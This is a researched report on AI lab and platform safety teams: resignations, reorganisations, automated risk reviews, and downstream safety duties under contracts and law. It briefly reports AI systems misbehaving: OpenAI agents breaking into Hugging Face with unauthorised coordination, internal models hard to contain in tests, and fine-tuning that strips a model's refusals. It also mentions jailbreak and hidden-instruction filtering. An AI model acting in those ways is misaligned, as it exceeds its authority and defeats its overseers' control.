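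Competing labs in the model spend half their computing power on research by assumption, so the model can't show how strongly real labs race. It does help explain why a safety team can persuade a company to add a filter but not to accept a delay. The filter costs some money, but the delay may give a rival the lead.

Safety teams at labs also face pressure from release dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on them to narrow their tests or approve a model too early, and proposes independent audits as a remedy. Alignment researchers can make a version of the quality argument, since customers don't want a coding model that tampers with its tests. That argument is weaker for dangers that only later models would pose, because addressing them doesn't improve the current product.

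The value of the company also matters, because labs pay staff partly in shares. An employee who argues for a long delay may be putting their own savings at risk. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and OpenAI has been preparing for its own listing. A listing brings investors who want growth, but it also obliges a company to disclose serious risks. Misleading investors about those risks can be expensive, so the company's lawyers may take more interest in the safety staff's work.

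Shares can also keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign. After Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise.

Skilled people are the hardest resource for labs to replace. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive by threatening to leave. No responsible AI team at a platform has shown comparable power. But OpenAI's staff used their power to support a chief executive, so this kind of power will not necessarily make a lab more cautious.

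### Resignations and warnings in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter (Hopkins, 2026), quotes what Coxon posted about the two labs: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself.

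Before resigning, Coxon helped build models and didn't belong to a safety team, so concern about catastrophe had spread beyond the people paid to study it. More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

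The head of a platform's fairness team would probably lose the job for publicly agreeing that the company is gambling with people's lives. Anthropic seems to allow its staff unusual freedom to speak, but Hubinger's answer gives little reason to think the company acts on what they say.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A week later, he said in a radio interview that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

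This is close to what platform staff told Ali and colleagues about launch dates. Robinson also raised an objection more specific to frontier AI, about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models in steps, watching for problems and improving its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, quotes Robinson's view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as models become more capable.

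Iterative deployment helps a company find faults that no test would have found, because customers reveal them. But it works better for mistakes a company can make up for with a refund than for catastrophic ones. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it had delayed Astra only weeks earlier. Both sides may be right, since a company can slow down after an alarming test and still rush its ordinary launches.

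Some people with concerns won't speak as openly as Robinson. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch didn't connect the dismissals with Robinson's resignation. Even if justified, the dismissals may make remaining employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough skilled people followed this advice, the labs would lose staff they can't easily replace and the public would notice. A few departures could instead reduce the pressure on a lab, if it replaced researchers worried about safety with others who argued less about delays. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the threat to leave makes complaints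 more effective, but that an organisation may lose the people most likely to improve it if its sharpest critics leave first.

Staying is probably worthwhile for someone who runs dangerous-capability tests as long as the results can still change a decision. Someone whose warnings never change anything has less reason to stay and may have more influence as an outside critic. But employees can't always tell whether their work can change decisions, particularly if executives listen politely.

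By November the worry had spread beyond a few people who had quit. Axios reported on the 24th that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether the labs should keep future models for internal use only.

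OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Staff who persuaded their company to cancel a release would therefore protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from harm the model caused while the lab used it for its own research.

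## What happens to the teams when companies cut or reorganise?

Companies usually close a team, move most of its members to product or research groups, and tell reporters that the work continues. Twitter and Twitch instead dismissed nearly everyone on their teams. The platforms made most of their cuts during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, while OpenAI has disbanded teams as the company grew.

| Date | Team | Size | Company's reason | What became of the staff | Who took over |
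|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 20 | To work directly with product teams | Most moved to product teams | Product teams |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | 18 | Heavy losses | Twitter dismissed all but one | Nobody named |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 7, down from 30 | To build the work into product teams | Most had already moved; the rest lost their posts | Product teams, Office of Responsible AI |
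| March 2023 | Twitch, responsible AI | A handful | The economy | Twitch dismissed them | Every team building AI products |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not published | To bring staff closer to products | Most moved to generative AI, some to infrastructure | The same people, in new groups |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Not published | Closer integration with research | Both leaders resigned; others moved or left | Other research teams |
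| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not published | None given in detail | The head resigned; others moved or left | Chief economist, for part of it |
| October 2025 | Meta, risk review | More than 100 jobs cut | Automation | Meta dismissed them | Software and the remaining reviewers |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 6 or 7 | Routine restructuring | Moved to other teams | The same people, in new posts |
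| July 2026 | OpenAI, all safety teams, merged with research | Not published | An earlier role in model development | The head of safety systems left; the teams stayed | Vice-president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (closure disputed) | Not published | Deeper integration | The head took another post | Separate leaders for each subject |

All the entries for labs are about OpenAI. It has reorganised often, but reporters also watch it more closely than any other lab, and the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman revealed details that companies normally keep private. Google's transfers don't appear because it moved its teams without breaking them up in the same way.

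### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and the company's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them. In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and not know what to do with them. Ethics and Society also wrote rules where none existed and made a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might harm people. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

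By 2022 the team was studying the OpenAI models that Microsoft wanted to put into its products, including Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E. The team warned in a memo that anyone who typed an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could get images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It presented this as a threat to Microsoft's brand, which was probably wise because purely ethical arguments rarely stop a launch. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy the artist's real work.

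Employees said Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a few test countries that October. The company said it had changed the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

The same month, a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told them that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company. One employee asked him to reconsider and reminded him of the harm Microsoft had already done to society. Montgomery refused, but he promised that the team was "evolving" and not going away. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting, so there is better evidence for Microsoft's motive than for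 the motives behind most reorganisations.

On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The closure was part of the 10,000 layoffs Microsoft had announced in January, which is why some accounts date it to that month.

Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and seven salaries were trivial by comparison. A wish to move faster therefore explains the October reorganisation better than cost does. The reorganisation removed far more people from the team than the layoffs did.

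Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff to its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI for six years. A spokesman told the Washington Post, in an article reposted by Prasashan, that hundreds of people worked on these issues, including some former members of the team. These staffing figures are a fair answer to anyone who thinks Microsoft gave up on responsible AI, but they don't settle the employees' narrower complaint that the company had lost the people who turned its principles into designs.

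### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to July 2026

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August.

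The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. It closed in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

Both closures came up in court in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined in 2021 (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). OpenAI director Zico Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). Outsiders have no list of the projects that ended.

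Mission Alignment, the small team that promoted OpenAI's mission, is a weaker example, although several news reports call it the successor to Superalignment. Counting it as a lost group of alignment researchers would make OpenAI's record look worse than it is. When OpenAI dissolved the team, it said the members would do similar work in their new posts and attributed the change to the routine restructuring of a fast-growing company (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

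The merger in July 2026 affected many more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. In his memo, which WIRED saw, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases.

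Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is sensible when release cycles are shorter, because a team that sees a model two weeks before launch can't do much about how OpenAI trained it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports critics' reasonable objection that a team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, though they quoted no figures. The safety teams' new boss, Glaese, came from alignment and so at least knew their work, but also had to answer for research progress.

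### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Preparedness team had already changed leaders several times. OpenAI moved the team's founder, Aleksander Madry, to another research role in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had started Facebook's responsible AI work, later led the team and stepped down in spring 2025.

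By then, others held some of its authority. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who led the Safety Advisory Group, was in effect running all the governance work, including deciding which protections were necessary. A former employee told the same newsletter that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what the company had promised and who was working on it. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios.

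In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work on subjects such as biological risk and hacking. OpenAI described this as streamlining before its stock market listing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

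OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Engadget and TNW handled OpenAI's denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes an apology for the original story and explains that only the leadership had changed, since Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. TNW kept its original article and added OpenAI's denial at the top. It also admitted that it should have asked for comment first and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

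The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that different people are responsible for different dangers, and that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, now studies AI that improves itself. Whether a "team" still exists depends on how closely the people leading each area work together, and neither account gives enough detail to tell.

The division follows the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so each tracked danger still has someone in charge. But a problem that spans categories may have no one in charge of all of it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, they combined skilled hacking with unauthorised coordination. A cybersecurity leader could assess the hacking without being responsible for the coordination. Jain could assess both together, but also has to run the rest of safety systems, and so has less time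 for this than a dedicated head of preparedness would have had.

OpenAI's caution over Astra is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, because it began about a week after the reported change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work on 18 August, the same day it denied disbanding Preparedness. Altman had acknowledged that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". But staff had probably planned many of the tests before the reorganisation, and the Hugging Face attack had put everyone on alert.

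A company can also weaken safety work without changing any team. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, made a similar complaint to the company's safety oversight groups. They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals was discouraging open disagreement. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

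Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI hasn't published enough for an outsider to judge who is right.

### Are ethics teams cut first?

People often claim that companies single out ethics teams for cuts, but closures alone can't prove it. A company that dismisses 16% of its staff by closing whole teams will close roughly one team in six, and each of those teams will lose everyone. Testing the claim requires comparing the ethics team's loss with the company-wide cut and checking which other teams the company closed.

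Twitter is the clearest case. It dismissed 17 of the 18 people on its machine-learning ethics team, or 94%, while the company lost about half its staff in the first round and about three-quarters in the end. A proportional cut would have removed 9 people from the team at first and 13 or 14 in total. According to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), Twitter cut the team days before the first mass layoffs, which would mean the team did go first. Its members had expected this and hurried to publish months of research before Musk took over.

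Twitch laid off about 400 of its 2,500 employees (16%), including its entire responsible AI team. This was one decision about a team with only a handful of members. Twitch had set up the team the year before to look for bias in the software that recommends streamers to viewers.

How heavily the layoffs hit Microsoft's responsible AI staff depends on whom you count. The company cut under 5% of its employees but all of the Ethics and Society team. However, Microsoft said in 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. Losing the team's seven members would be about 2% of that group and at most about 6% of its full-time staff, which is close to the company-wide rate.

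Meta doesn't fit the claim well. It closed Responsible Innovation two months before its first mass layoffs, and most members kept jobs at the company. When Meta then dismissed 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, it closed Probability, a 50-person research group working on machine-learning infrastructure, according to VentureBeat. The group's job was to invent tools to make other teams more efficient, and it did not work on ethics. A former member described the work as separate from everyday software production.

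A team's distance from revenue may therefore matter more than its subject when companies make cuts. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, said companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". Long-range research is also a cost center. Trust and safety teams can be cut too. Esports News UK's *Amazon Layoffs affect Twitch employees, including Trust and Safety Team* reported that later layoffs at Amazon included trust and safety staff at Twitch.

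The ethics cuts of early 2023 affected dozens of people, out of tens of thousands who lost their jobs, according to a Financial Times article that Creatori di Futuro reposted as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. The companies' defenders cite these figures, but they don't show whether the cuts were proportionate, because the companies didn't publish what share of their workforce did ethics. If 50 of 50,000 dismissed workers, or 0.1%, did ethics, the cuts would be proportionate only if ethics staff were also 0.1% of the workforce.

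Cuts get more news coverage than hiring, because angry employees call reporters when a company closes a team, while hiring rarely prompts anyone to do so. Microsoft said its responsible AI group grew from 350 to more than 400 people in the second half of 2023, but this attracted much less attention than its loss of seven people. The growth figure also needs some caution, because Microsoft decides who counts as working on responsible AI. Google disputed the Financial Times' report that it had cut responsible AI jobs, and said it was still investing in these teams.

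On this evidence, small, separate ethics teams at platforms probably fared worse than the average team in 2022 and 2023, but there is no good evidence that companies cut responsible AI work as a whole faster than everything else. The claim does not describe OpenAI well, because none of its reorganisations in the table was part of a mass layoff.

### A central team or people in every product group?

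Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI defended their changes by arguing that safety specialists work best beside the people who build the product. Even Chowdhury, after losing her own team, saw advantages in this arrangement if a company is serious about it. TNW raised the possibility, in defence of OpenAI's split, that a distant central team may write careful warnings that nobody reads.

An embedded reviewer depends on a manager who wants to launch, and she also sees only her own product. If the invented travel company runs its booking assistant and its messaging tool for hosts on the same model but assigns a different reviewer to each, a mistranslation that one reviewer finds may remain in the other product for months. A central team would be more likely to check both.

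A central team can also do work that no product team would fund. A team building one Microsoft product had little reason to invent Judgment Call, although many groups could use it.

It is less clear whether staff have more job security in a central team or embedded in product groups. Microsoft could eliminate a central team in one video call, which would have been harder with 30 people spread across a dozen departments. But outsiders can see a team close. If a product group gradually moves its embedded ethicist to ordinary engineering work, nobody announces or reports it, and the company can still count her as responsible AI staff.

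Embedding specialists in other groups has also been a step towards closing the central team. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team into other groups about five months before it eliminated the rest. Meta began to decentralise its Responsible AI unit in 2022 and broke it up in November 2023, when The Information reported that most of its members were joining the generative AI group. Once most of the specialists have moved, the remaining team is too small to do its job properly, which makes it easier to argue that the company doesn't need it.

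Twitch's approach was the weakest. It laid off its specialists and made every team working on AI products accountable for bias. Engineers with a release to finish are unlikely to run fairness tests that nobody has shown them how to run.

The best arrangement probably depends on how quickly a mistake shows up. An unfair refund tool produces complaints within days, so a specialist inside the product team can find the cause and correct it, while a small central office sets common standards. Microsoft now has roughly this structure. A mistaken judgment about biological weapons may produce no complaints until it is too late. Testers of dangerous capabilities need to be close to the models, but somebody outside the team that wants to release the model should compare all the results and be able to object. OpenAI still has its Safety Advisory Group for that purpose. How well the group does this will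 depend on the information it gets from the three subject leaders.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta has moved reviewers and also replaced many of their decisions with software. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a new feature before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire, usually gets an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then confirms that it has met them.

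Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. The documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep overseeing products for users in the European Union, so European law may have kept some human reviewers in place.

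Automating routine checks, such as approving a change to a button's colour, is reasonable because it gives reviewers more time for products like chatbots that talk to children. Software also applies the same rule every time.

But the software has to sort the cases correctly. Suppose product teams submit 1,000 changes and the software clears 900 as routine. If 1% of those carry a serious risk that the questionnaire missed, nine risky changes reach users without human review. Meta said it would audit the automated decisions. If auditors read a random 5% of the 900, they have only a 37% chance of finding any of the nine. They would do better to focus on products for teenagers and on answers that don't match what the product does. The people filling in the questionnaire have an incentive to avoid answers that they know would bring in a human reviewer, because they want to launch.

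In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to the New York Times. The company told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. The cuts were several times the size of the Responsible Innovation team and included people who had once had to approve a product before launch. Meta laid off more people in 2026, but it isn't clear how many of them worked on safety or risk.

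## What safety duties and warnings pass from the lab to the platform?

A platform that cuts its own reviewers depends more on the protections that come with its models. Meta trains many of its models and can test them at any stage. The invented travel company rents the model behind its booking assistant from a lab, so it relies mostly on the lab for information about the model's dangerous abilities. The lab provides a system card, a contract with a usage policy, and a model that already refuses some requests. It also monitors use and occasionally sends warnings. If the company used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, it would get the refusals, a licence and whatever documentation the developer chose to publish.

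### What comes with a rented model

A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people who reach the model through the customer's own app. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the lab's rules prohibit weapons development and attempts to get round its safeguards. If a traveller asks a travel company's booking assistant how to make a nerve agent, the company is responsible under the contract, even if it never intended the assistant to discuss chemistry.

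Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to the end users of products that use Claude. It forbids work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, including planning their use. It also states that "Users are responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" follow the policy, including when the agents act through browsers and other tools.

The policy gives much more detailed instructions for ordinary harms than for weapons. If the travel company used Claude to decide insurance claims, it would need a qualified person to review each refusal, and it would have to tell the traveller that AI was involved. The policy forbids weapons work but doesn't ask customers to test whether their product would help with it. That is reasonable, since a travel company employs no weapons specialists.

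Anthropic does the specialist safety work itself. Its Safeguards team looks for violations and can "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" a customer's access. Customers can apply to Anthropic for looser filters if they need them for legitimate work on hacking or the life sciences.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has sorted customers' requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5. If OpenAI repeatedly rates an organisation's requests as high-risk, the organisation gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. The checks currently focus on biology and chemistry, but OpenAI can also suspend access over suspicious hacking activity.

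A customer can limit the damage by attaching to each request a code that identifies the end user, such as a scrambled email address. OpenAI can then block only the user who causes a problem. It recommends these codes but doesn't require them. Without them, one traveller who keeps asking about toxins could get the booking assistant shut down for everyone.

OpenAI can't currently unblock a code, so a biology student blocked by mistake would stay blocked. It also asks customers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, which trust and safety teams do every day with scammers. A moderator at the travel company could therefore enforce a lab's decision about a suspected biological threat, perhaps without knowing the reason.

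OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to attack their own product before launch, have people review its output, make users log in and give them a way to report problems. It suggests testing whether someone can talk the assistant into ignoring its instructions. A responsible AI team could do all of this without knowing anything about weapons.

Business customers have some financial reason to keep protections switched on. OpenAI promises to cover them against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but under its service terms, a customer loses this cover if it disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. Because the promise concerns infringement, it gives the travel company no particular reason to worry about weapons.

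The system card is of limited use to a platform because it describes the model as the lab tested it, without the instructions, customer records and refund tool that the travel company adds. The card may report how often the model refused questions about weapons, but the company still has to find out whether the assistant will refund the wrong person. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, charities and academics, asks developers in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to document their models' limits and safe uses for the companies that build on them. It adds that those companies still need to assess the risks of their own applications.

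Customers get few warnings about incidents. They can subscribe to automatic alerts about their own traffic, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. Such an alert would tell the travel company about its own suspicious users, but not about a new jailbreak that had worked on another customer's assistant. For specialised models with open weights, Partnership on AI recommends notifying partners of significant incidents but does not include this in its minimum practices.

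### Who has which duties in Europe and California

The EU AI Act calls a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market a "provider". A "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, often someone else's. The travel company is a downstream provider because it built the booking assistant, and it is also a deployer.

| Role in the EU AI Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
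| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The same dates |
| Downstream provider | Make sure people know they are talking to AI; for high-risk systems, also manage risks and keep technical records | 2 August 2026; December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
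| Deployer | Avoid banned uses, such as harmful manipulation; for high-risk systems, also follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system | 2 February 2025; December 2027 for most high-risk systems |

The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to take effect the same day, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of them to December 2027. These rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and exams, so they don't apply to an assistant that changes hotel bookings.

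Under the EU AI Act, managing catastrophic risk is mainly the model provider's job. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider has to give downstream companies documentation, but it reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Downstream companies have no right to a copy of those reports. A developer that releases a model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to give downstream companies the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

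California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, focuses even more on the labs. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A lab must publish a report with each new frontier model that states the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large labs must also publish a frontier safety framework. Labs have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A platform that only rents a model can read the published documents, but the law gives it no duties and no right to see the incident reports.

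Both laws make the company best able to test for catastrophic risks responsible for finding them. This arrangement is weaker when a customer changes the model after the company has tested it.

### When a customer changes the model

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that downstream developers can raise a model's risk by weakening its protections or by making it more capable. Further training, called fine-tuning, can do either.

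The protections can be weakened cheaply, and even by accident. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers secretly trained GPT-4 to obey harmful instructions through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. In another, training on ordinary, harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A platform could accidentally weaken its assistant's protections this way while training it to sound friendlier.

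They also cite a study of techniques that improve a finished model. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company might fine-tune a model for a good reason, such as improving its defence against hackers, and also make it better at attacking.

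There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused the damage. They consider it plausible that modified image models produced some of the deepfakes in the news.

Regulators could respond to the risks of modified models in at least three ways. They could require downstream developers to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are thousands of these developers, including individuals and small firms, and a company that rents a model may not have enough access to it to find faults. Regulators could instead make the original developer add safeguards and restrict what customers can change. This would put the burden on fewer and richer companies, but no lab can foresee every modification, and a cautious one might forbid harmless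 changes too. The third option is to add no new rules and instead clarify who is liable for damage or issue voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both a model's original developers and the downstream developers who modify it. They want any regulation of original developers to cover the risks from later modifications, and would add targeted duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Their proposals don't cover companies that use a model unchanged.

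This order makes sense for rented models, because the lab can inspect the training data and cut off a customer. It works less well for open-weight models. After release, the original developer can't withdraw the model or control what people do to it, while a company that downloads it has full access and is better able to test its own changes. The case for duties on downstream developers is therefore strongest for these models.

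European guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But if fine-tuning takes 1% of the original computing power, a company could do 30 times as much fine-tuning and stay below the limit. The limit is based on computing power, and a change that uses little of it can still remove a model's refusals.

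A platform can check for accidental damage without hiring a weapons expert. Suppose the travel company's model refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests from a standard test set, but only 430 after training on old customer conversations. The company's refund statistics wouldn't show this drop, but the company could detect it by running the same 500 requests before and after each round of training and counting the refusals. Neither law requires the travel company to run this test.

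### Open-weight models at Airbnb and DoorDash

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's three main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record). None of the three companies immediately responded to The Record's request for comment.

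The chairs worry mostly about dependence on China and want the United States to build its own open models. Their report is still useful evidence about safety because all three companies gave the committees documents and briefings.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The company could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one would take about six months.

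Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had not paid any. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But Alibaba doesn't see the requests to Airbnb's copy of Qwen, so any monitoring is up to Airbnb. Alibaba can't spot a dangerous user, send a warning email or cut off access.

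The model's built-in refusals do come with the download, including some that a travel company wouldn't choose. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square, which would be a problem in a guide to Beijing. Customisation may have changed this in Airbnb's version. People can also remove the refusals that protect the public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in the joint report that stripping the safeguards from a powerful hacking model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars.

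Airbnb's assistant probably adds little to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an attacker can download Qwen instead. The company's more immediate concern is that nobody outside it monitors the assistant's conversations for problems.

Airbnb also uses a monitored model in the same product. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told The Information that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen for its customer service agent, which also uses OpenAI's models. Two guests could send the agent the same alarming question, and a lab might see only one of the messages.

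Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, but buyers didn't know this until an independent developer identified the original model. Before then, a bank using Anysphere's Cursor couldn't have looked up the tests on the original model or known that a warning about Moonshot applied to it. The committee chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least solve that problem.

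### What these companies publish about their testing

*How Airbnb guardrailed its AI customer support agent* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a summary of a talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, is the most detailed public description of the company's safety testing. Airbnb's software first strips out tricks such as disguised or encoded text. Classifiers then check both the customer's message and the agent's draft reply for jailbreaks, harmful content and hidden instructions. The system also recognises repeat offenders and deletes blocked messages from the conversation so they can't influence later replies.

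Before switching on a filter, Airbnb runs it silently on real traffic to see what it would have blocked. One of these trials showed that a proposed setting would have blocked legitimate messages. When a new attack appears, staff can start with a list of forbidden patterns and train a classifier later. These methods became the basis of a company-wide risk platform.

This is serious work, and much of it resembles what a lab's safeguards team does. But the summary doesn't name the model or give failure rates, so an outsider can't tell how well the filters work. It also doesn't mention tests for weapons knowledge or for whether the model stops refusing harmful requests after customisation. Airbnb's *Tech Blog* includes posts on removing personal data from text and on a small customised model that matched the quality of the leading labs' models at 1% of the cost. These posts are useful to other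 engineers but don't replace a system card.

The companies have not published all of their testing. Prokerala's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* reports that the committees reviewed internal evaluation records, after asking DoorDash in July for detailed information about how it evaluates and deploys Chinese models. The committees got that material only through a congressional investigation, and a smaller platform using the same models may never be investigated.

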